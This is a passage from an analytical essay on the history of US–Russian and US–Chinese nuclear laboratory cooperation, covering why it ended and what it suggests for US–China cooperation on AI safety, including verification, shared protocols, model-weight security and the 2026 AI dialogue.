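Russian accounts largely match those of the laboratory staff, who have an obvious interest in blaming Washington. Vorontsova says the topics strayed far from warhead safety, and that Rosatom became concerned when proposals for civilian jobs and commercial products started to appear under WSSX. Voznyuk says the words "transparency" and "arms control" crept in, and that the authorities rejected this work as they had rejected the computer modelling. Paul White of Los Alamos admits that the Americans used WSSX to develop monitoring techniques for a storage site that belonged under Nunn–Lugar. But both governments had agreed to the wider scope in 2000, so Washington was not solely to blame.

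It is hard to say how much Russian fear of spies contributed. Vorontsova says tighter security played a role "to some extent". The long refusals to let Americans into the warhead plants fit such a fear, but a security service does not need to suspect anyone in particular to keep foreigners out of them.

### Science for one side, security for the other

In the epilogue to his book, Hecker argues that by 2014 the two governments wanted different things. Washington was willing to continue the security work but withheld approval for joint work on science and nuclear energy, while Moscow welcomed the science and energy work but no longer wanted help securing its own nuclear complex. Each government treated the work the other wanted as a favour. Hecker thinks both were wrong, because each needed cooperation in all three areas.

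The Russian scientists had been asking for joint science since before the Soviet collapse, and their wishes had changed little. In the 1990s they got it along with fences, inventories and salaries, all of which they needed. Twenty years later the United States was offering the security work without the science, and Russia was in a position to refuse. Officials and experts whom GAO interviewed for its February 2020 report said that Russia would not discuss nuclear security unless the United States also discussed nuclear energy, safety and science, a condition the United States had refused.

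Official Russian statements from 2016 also support Hecker's account. World Nuclear News' *Russia withdraws from US nuclear cooperation* reports the government's complaint that the Americans had cancelled meetings and events on nuclear energy, which it said could count as a violation of the 2013 agreement. The government presented the suspension as a response to sanctions, and the foreign ministry said Moscow could "no longer trust Washington in such a sensitive sphere" (AFP, *Russia suspends US joint nuclear energy research*, 2016). Rosatom's spokesperson was more matter-of-fact about the reactors, saying that it had fulfilled its contracts and planned no more because converted reactors are less efficient at making medical isotopes (Interfax, *Russia ceases cooperation with U.S. on research reactor conversation, suspends scientific developments*, 2016).

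The political break over Ukraine determined when the cooperation ended. Before 2014, whenever an agreement lapsed, the governments could usually find or negotiate another. After the break, they stopped almost everything within a year. Each government lost little by stopping because it was no longer getting what it most wanted. Russia found the help it received somewhat demeaning, and the US government already regarded the joint science as a concession.

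### The American ban

Congress then made the break harder to reverse. Since fiscal year 2015, its annual spending and defense laws have largely prohibited the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that ran the program, from funding new work in Russia. At first, the energy secretary could waive the ban by telling Congress that a project was in the national security interest, explaining why, and waiting 15 days. From fiscal year 2017, the secretary could waive it only to address an urgent nuclear-related threat in Russia, and the secretaries of defense and state had to agree. As of February 2020, no secretary had used the waiver.

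One small project survived both the Russian decision and the American ban. The Energy Department kept working with Rostekhnadzor, Russia's civilian nuclear regulator, on rules for protecting nuclear material, and gave technical support for 11 regulations. Department officials reasoned that the law banned assistance, while this project was an exchange of useful ideas in which both sides paid a share. The part of the program that looked least like aid was therefore the part that survived, though this is only one case, and writing regulations is less sensitive than entering a plutonium store.

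### What was left unfinished

When the work stopped, the program was active at 25 Russian sites. GAO found in 2020 that the Energy Department had completed many of its projects there, but the department's records were too incomplete for an exact count. The American team estimated that 90 percent of the projects at one site were complete, and other sites were further behind. At one of those, workers had not finished installing several kilometres of new fence, guard towers and sensors. Another lost a $1 million project to move the guards closer to what they were guarding and a $300,000 software update for its central alarm station. The Americans had set the money aside, but Russia ended the cooperation before signing.

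The sites had become better at looking after their systems. American teams rated each site on seven points, including training, maintenance and testing. Between GAO's 2010 review and the last assessments, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high ratings rose by about half and the number of low ratings fell by about half. But many sites still had some low ratings, and some of the early cameras and monitoring equipment were already obsolete.

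Nobody in Washington can say much publicly about what has happened since. The best direct evidence dates from 2014 or earlier, because American staff can no longer visit the sites to check, for example, whether the radiation detectors at the doors work. For the 2020 report, the Russian government refused GAO's requests for interviews, and the CIA did not provide the threat information GAO had requested. Some of the people GAO interviewed thought Russia was spending enough on security, and others doubted it.

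GAO also consulted six experts from outside government, who considered theft by insiders the greatest danger. They expected Russian managers to maintain fences and guards but neglect the controls and accounting that catch employees who steal. One noted that the security services had tightened their control over the closed cities, which might reduce the danger for a while but could also make people at the sites complacent. If the experts are right, Russia has partly returned to the Soviet method of guarding plutonium.

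### The shorter program with China

The United States also tried laboratory cooperation with China, but it collapsed much sooner. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) describes this history. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with close ties to the Chinese weapons program, sought cooperation with Los Alamos from the late 1970s. In 1982 he arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of the laboratory, to visit China's nuclear test site. The Chinese asked Agnew for help with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it.

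Hecker went to China twice in 1994 and recommended much the same approach as in Russia, starting with scientific research to build trust. Curtis supported him. But the State Department limited the program to nonproliferation and protecting nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised all the laboratories' dealings with China. Yang had advised Hecker that a scientist could work directly with the Chinese weapons academy, but an official would have to go through the military commission in Beijing, and that there should be "no mixing" of the two channels. The American arrangement mixed scientific and official contacts from the start, and Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

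The program still led to workshops, which began in 1996, and joint projects, which began in 1997. For a week in June 1998, American and Chinese specialists at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian institute in Beijing, demonstrated a complete system for protecting nuclear material to Chinese officials and people from the nuclear industry. The demonstration was based on much the same idea as VNIIEF's model vault.

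That same year the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W88, an American submarine-launched warhead, and some information on six other American warheads. The Cox Report, finished in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use parts of it in its next long-range missiles.

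In March the *New York Times* reported a theft of secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a scientist there. Prosecutors had him held in solitary confinement but never charged him with espionage. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. In September 2000 the newspaper admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

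A group of Stanford scholars wrote that the Cox Report had some important facts wrong, that several of its conclusions were unwarranted, and that readers could not tell how much China had learned from spying and how much from open publications. A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed with Cox that China had obtained classified information by espionage and that this had probably sped up its work. But the panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it found no effect yet on the weapons China had deployed. It also urged the government to weigh the value of scientific contacts before giving them up.

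Hecker directed Los Alamos until 1997, so he is not neutral about accusations against it, but the dates support him on one point. The program's workshops and joint projects cannot have been the source of the leak, because the informant appeared in 1995, a year before the first workshop. The dates do not rule out older contacts, since Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting Los Alamos since the 1980s. This distinction made no difference to Congress and the agencies, which strongly discouraged further contact. The Chinese government broke off relations with the American laboratories for several years.

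Six agencies closely supervised the US–Chinese program, but it still ended because of a spying scandal it had not caused. It was also easier to suspect than the Russian program, because China clearly had more to learn. The United States had carried out 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715, but China only about 45.

In late 2003, Linton Brooks, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration, wrote to offer China renewed cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese weapons research, wanted the letter to add that past cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Brooks could persuade his colleagues to accept "legal", but after the Cox Report they would not accept "beneficial". Qian would not give way, because the report had humiliated the Chinese scientists too. Many people in China now believed that their celebrated bomb designers had merely copied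 the Americans.

Chinese civilian institutes did resume work with the American laboratories, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training center outside Beijing. According to Hecker, the Chinese weapons academy continued its scientific cooperation with VNIIEF and VNIITF throughout. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official American engagement with China on nuclear security. Experts from the two countries still meet unofficially, most recently at the training center in July 2026.

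### Proposals to start again

There have been many proposals for reviving the work with Russia. In 2017 NTI and a Russian research center listed 51 joint projects, including research on protecting nuclear stores against drones. The people GAO interviewed in 2020 suggested technical visits in both directions, training, and talks about reactivating the 2013 research agreement. They expected any new program to be smaller and cheaper than the old one, and to involve little or no American money for Russian buildings. Even such a program might not be fully equal, since many Russian sites could not pay for their staff to travel.

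Mayhew (2021) argued in *Back to the Future* that restoring the laboratory exchanges would be a relatively easy first step towards better relations. He published this in November 2021, five months after Presidents Biden and Putin met and three months before Russia invaded Ukraine. After the invasion, even the older forms of nuclear contact broke down. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Inspections under the treaty had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic (PBS, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*), and it expired in February 2026.

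Within hours, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would resume the high-level military talks they had suspended in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026). That reopens a channel between the armed forces, but cooperation between the laboratories would need separate decisions. Russia would have to lift its suspension of the 2013 agreement, which it chose not to cancel so that it could return when "the general context of relations" allowed. Under the rules GAO described in 2020, the US Energy Department would need either a waiver that no secretary had ever granted or projects in which each country paid its own costs.

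## What the precedent can and cannot show about AI safety

Arguments about AI that cite US–Soviet nuclear cooperation do not always refer to the lab-to-lab program. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) begins with the Joint Verification Experiment, as evidence that intense rivals can still make progress on arms control. It also mentions that the United States shared the basic design of permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks to argue that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own benefit.

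These episodes were too small to be good evidence that specialists from rival states can work together for years on something complicated. The Joint Verification Experiment settled how to measure one quantity, and the early locks were simple enough to explain in a conversation. The laboratory program is better evidence. Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, uses the warhead exchange with Russia as one of four cases for a theory about when such work is possible.

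### Why complicated safety technology is hard to share

The United States sometimes shared its nuclear safety technology and sometimes refused, even though an accidental nuclear explosion anywhere would be bad for everyone. The usual explanations for refusing are that helping a rival is politically damaging and might improve its weapons. Ding adds that the technology itself matters. A simple device is little more than an idea, and the economist Thomas Schelling thought that a twelve-year-old who had been told the idea behind early locks on nuclear weapons could quickly grasp how they worked.

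More complex devices depend on tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. An expert who wants to help has to respond to what his counterpart is building, and a careless response can reveal how his own country's weapons work. During the warhead exchange, American specialists who knew their Russian colleagues well could warn them against an unworkable approach without describing the American one. Ding concludes that states can share complex safety technology only if their scientists have already worked together enough to trust each other.

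| Partner | Technology | Earlier technical ties | Did the United States share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Simple | Weak | Yes |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex | Weak | No |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex | Weak | No |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex | Strong | Yes |

The theory fits all four cases, but so does the cruder explanation that the United States shared its technology only with Moscow. Moscow had the only other arsenal that could destroy America, so an accident there posed the greatest danger. Its weapons designers also already knew enough that sharing would reveal less to them. Pakistan also differs from the others because the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty does not recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations by counting.

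China's case is hard to interpret. Its scientists had more contact with the American laboratories than the word "weak" suggests. Los Alamos hosted a Chinese delegation in July 1978, and according to Hecker, one of its members, Yang Fujia, had known a Los Alamos theorist since 1964, when both were young researchers in Copenhagen. Danny Stillman, a Los Alamos scientist who visited Chinese nuclear sites, also recalled that the Chinese asked for help with an older generation of locks in the early 1990s. The United States refused, even though a lack of trust between scientists should not have mattered much if the locks were simple. Its reasons were probably political, as the request came a few years after the killings around Tiananmen Square.

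Ding can accept this, because he says technology matters alongside politics. His theory is believable mainly because people who took part in the exchanges describe the mechanism at work. Their testimony supports the claim that earlier ties make it easier to share complex techniques safely. It is much weaker evidence that such ties are always necessary, and no evidence that governments will allow the sharing once the ties exist.

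### Which AI research is safest to share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together at the lowest risk. They worry that joint work could make the best AI systems more capable worldwide, or help one rival catch up with the other. It could also expose secrets outside AI, for example if researchers who study AI-driven cyberattacks need to know how a country's networks are built. Finally, it could let a partner do harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

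Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification to be one of the two safer areas for cooperation. Verification here means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. Confirming the figure does not help anyone build a better model. Inspectors might still learn about the data center's security, and a partner who helped design the checking device could leave a flaw in it to exploit later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find the flaws. Cryptographers did something similar from 1997 to 2000, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public contest for a new encryption standard. Anybody could submit a design and try to break the others, and people who distrusted the US government could check the result for themselves.

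The other safer area is shared protocols, such as written procedures for reporting an accident or deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. These mostly record what all sides already know, so there is little to leak. The danger is that governments can use standards to favour their own companies.

Testing models together carries risks because the tricks testers use to draw out a model's best performance also make it more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step," for example, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their systems. And a test for a dangerous ability gives anyone who wants that ability a way to measure progress. Sharing infrastructure, such as a joint computing cluster for safety research, is risky too, because people can use the computers for almost anything. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out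 cooperation in either area. For instance, they consider it fairly safe to study together why tests are unreliable, or to test whether models produce false or biased content.

The comparison covers only risk and leaves the benefits for later research. This is a limitation because a topic can be safe to discuss only because nothing valuable is shared. The comparison also fits the nuclear program imperfectly. Most of the program's money went to equipment in buildings, which is closest to infrastructure, and that equipment was safe to share because a fence or a door detector has only one use. The information barrier is the obvious precedent for AI verification. But physicists could agree that half a kilogram of weapon-grade plutonium mattered, whereas it is much less clear which yes-or-no question about a training run would separate a dangerous model from a harmless one.

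### Where the analogy strains

The most common objection to the precedent is that Russia in the 1990s was a weakened partner, with unpaid scientists and a government that wanted American help, while China is a strong and active rival. This is a good objection to copying the contracts and the aid, which Russia itself rejected once it had recovered. It is a weaker objection to an exchange, because Soviet weapons scientists were asking for joint work while their country was still a superpower, and its collapse mostly changed minds in Washington.

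*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) provides some further evidence. It describes projects that Stanford's security center ran with Chinese nuclear agencies between 2014 and 2020, including work on security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. These projects went ahead even though China did not need rescuing at the time. They built on older relationships between American and Chinese scientists, as Ding would expect, but because a university ran them, they are little evidence of what the two governments would allow their most secret institutions to do.

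A more serious difference is that AI safety research can also make AI more capable, whereas fences around nuclear material do not improve bombs. Researchers call this effect a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers and makes it both better behaved and a much better product. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, replies that what matters is the balance between the gains in safety and capability. He thinks America would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. That seems right in principle, but nobody knows how to measure "25 percent safer", and two rivals would have strong reasons to dispute the figures. The nuclear laboratories could usually avoid this argument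 by choosing topics that did not involve the warhead itself. AI has fewer topics that avoid it, though guarding a model against theft is one.

Even there the comparison is imperfect, because a thief can copy a model's weights, the file of numbers produced by training, and leave the original in place. Material accounting detects a theft by finding that something is missing, so it would not detect the copying. Only the other parts of MPC&A carry over, as barriers around the computers and rules about who may open the file. A government also cannot recover a copied file the way the Russians recovered the uranium from Murmansk, and some companies publish their weights for anyone to download. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, whereas plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. A stolen model therefore loses value to a rival state, but it remains about as dangerous in the hands of a terrorist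 if it can already help him.

An AI exchange would also involve different institutions. Hecker ran a government laboratory and dealt with directors of other government laboratories, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. These companies compete with each other as well as with foreign ones, and much of what their engineers know is a trade secret. The United States and China do have more open scientific contact than the weapons laboratories ever had. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has supplied more co-authors for American papers on AI safety than any other country. However, most American safety papers have no foreign author, and a university researcher may know little about how a leading company tests its newest model.

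Openness also makes it harder to know whom one is dealing with. At a Washington banquet in 1979, Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, dined with a physicist he knew as K. C. Wang, without realising that Wang had led the experimental work on the Chinese bomb. When Hecker went to Sarov in 1992, by contrast, he knew that his hosts worked on nuclear weapons.

Finally, AI experts disagree about the danger. Everyone at Sarov and Los Alamos knew what a few kilograms of plutonium could do, and the Americans could offer established methods for protecting it. Sheehan points out that even the leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful, so there may not yet be an AI equivalent of the model vault to demonstrate. But an unsolved problem can be a good reason to work together. The first joint experiments between Los Alamos and VNIIEF were on physics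 problems that neither side had solved, and the partners got on well partly because neither was teaching the other. Some agreement about AI is possible too. The United States and China both took part in the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which 30 countries produced in 2024 to summarise what researchers knew.

### Who should choose the topics

The history seems to support opposite conclusions about government control. In the China program of the 1990s, committees from each government approved every topic in advance. The Americans checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, decided which parts of the laboratories they could enter, and briefed their own scientists on how to handle sensitive questions. One can reasonably count these controls as a safeguard, since nobody has shown that the program leaked weapons secrets. But Hecker thinks the supervision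 stifled the program and caused Los Alamos to lose its ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

Both views can be right, because governments controlled the Russian program too. But the scientists in that program proposed the work themselves, within Washington's ground rules, and could drop a topic that came too close to a secret. In the Chinese case, officials decided what the scientists should discuss. For AI, this suggests that governments should list the forbidden topics and let specialists choose from the rest, with someone checking their choices.

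Advance approval can stop a scientist from saying too much, but it did not protect the China program from Congress after the Cox Report. A spy scandal at any American AI company could likewise discredit an AI exchange, whether or not the exchange was responsible.

### Whether a lead helps

The advice about unequal partners also conflicts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that the United States could hold AI talks with China because "we are in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). Intelsat, the international satellite network founded in 1964, is a precedent for this. The United States was years ahead in communications satellites and could largely dictate the terms, and its company Comsat began with about 60 percent of the votes. Members shared ground station designs so widely that the Soviet Union and Cuba were using them by 1979. Almost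 all the launches, whose technology could also serve missiles, stayed in Florida.

Hecker's experience was the opposite. He found it simpler to work with the Russians than with the Chinese because the Russians knew as much about bombs as he did. The Chinese program was less advanced, and he thought each exchange with the Chinese was riskier because they stood to gain more from it.

These experiences are compatible if a lead makes it easier to agree to talks but harder to discuss technical details. The leader feels secure enough to begin and has more influence over the rules. Once specialists discuss how something works, however, any accidental disclosure is more valuable to the side that is behind. Intelsat worked despite a large gap because its leader could hand over one part of the system and keep another. In AI, such a division is feasible for written protocols or incident reports but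 much harder for advanced testing methods.

The side that is behind also has secrets to protect. In 1996 Sandia proposed a joint experiment with a Chinese nuclear test institute on how to tell underground explosions from ordinary tremors. The institute declined, apparently because the Americans could have used the results to work out how powerful past Chinese tests had been. A Chinese AI company might likewise refuse a seemingly harmless measurement if it revealed how many chips the company had.

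The American lead is also not certain to last. Sheehan warns that the next breakthrough in testing or safety may come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with far less computing power. A government that waits to cooperate until it is comfortably ahead, or until the two sides are exactly level, may wait a long time.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, a useful promise that required no technical exchange.

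Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", and that China's foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May that the governments would hold a dialogue. Of all the possible subjects, keeping models from such actors is the closest to what the nuclear laboratories did well. The laboratories made most progress against theft, which was a danger to both the United States and Russia, and ran into trouble when arms control between the two countries became part of the work.

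The US and China have held one round of the dialogue, by China's count. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) describes American and Chinese economic officials discussing a communication channel for AI on 20 September. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI during this round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that week, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round would be in November and that the governments would also set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

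On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and he looked ahead to another meeting between the presidents in Shenzhen the following week (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). As of 17 November, the November round of talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bucknall and colleagues note that an incident protocol would also have to specify what information the two sides share, with whom, and how serious an incident must be before anyone has to report it.

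Holding AI talks within trade talks is convenient because the officials already meet, but it invites bargaining. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese promises of more safety. Sheehan agrees, arguing that a government will not do difficult safety work properly if it sees the work as a concession. The US–Russian cooperation supports him to some extent, since it ended after each government had come to see the work the other wanted as a favour.

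Sheehan's alternative is "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer out of self-interest, whatever the other does. The two countries would tell each other about new threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or escaping human control. Officials would discuss the sensitive subjects, and experts would discuss the rest in unofficial meetings. China could contribute its experience of registering and testing models under mandatory rules. None of this requires either side to trust the other's promises. Sheehan expects that in a long enough conversation, specialists can tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, although they cannot be sure those counterparts will act on it.

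This is much less than the nuclear laboratories did, but it is probably the better choice for now, because the two governments have not agreed on what they could safely build together, and parallel work continues if the talks break down. However, if Ding is right, parallel work can pass on only the simpler techniques. RAND's advice has the same difficulty. RAND prefers to avoid technical matters, yet it also says that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Diplomats comparing written protocols will not create that record. The people who test the models would have to attend, and the same people would have to keep coming back.
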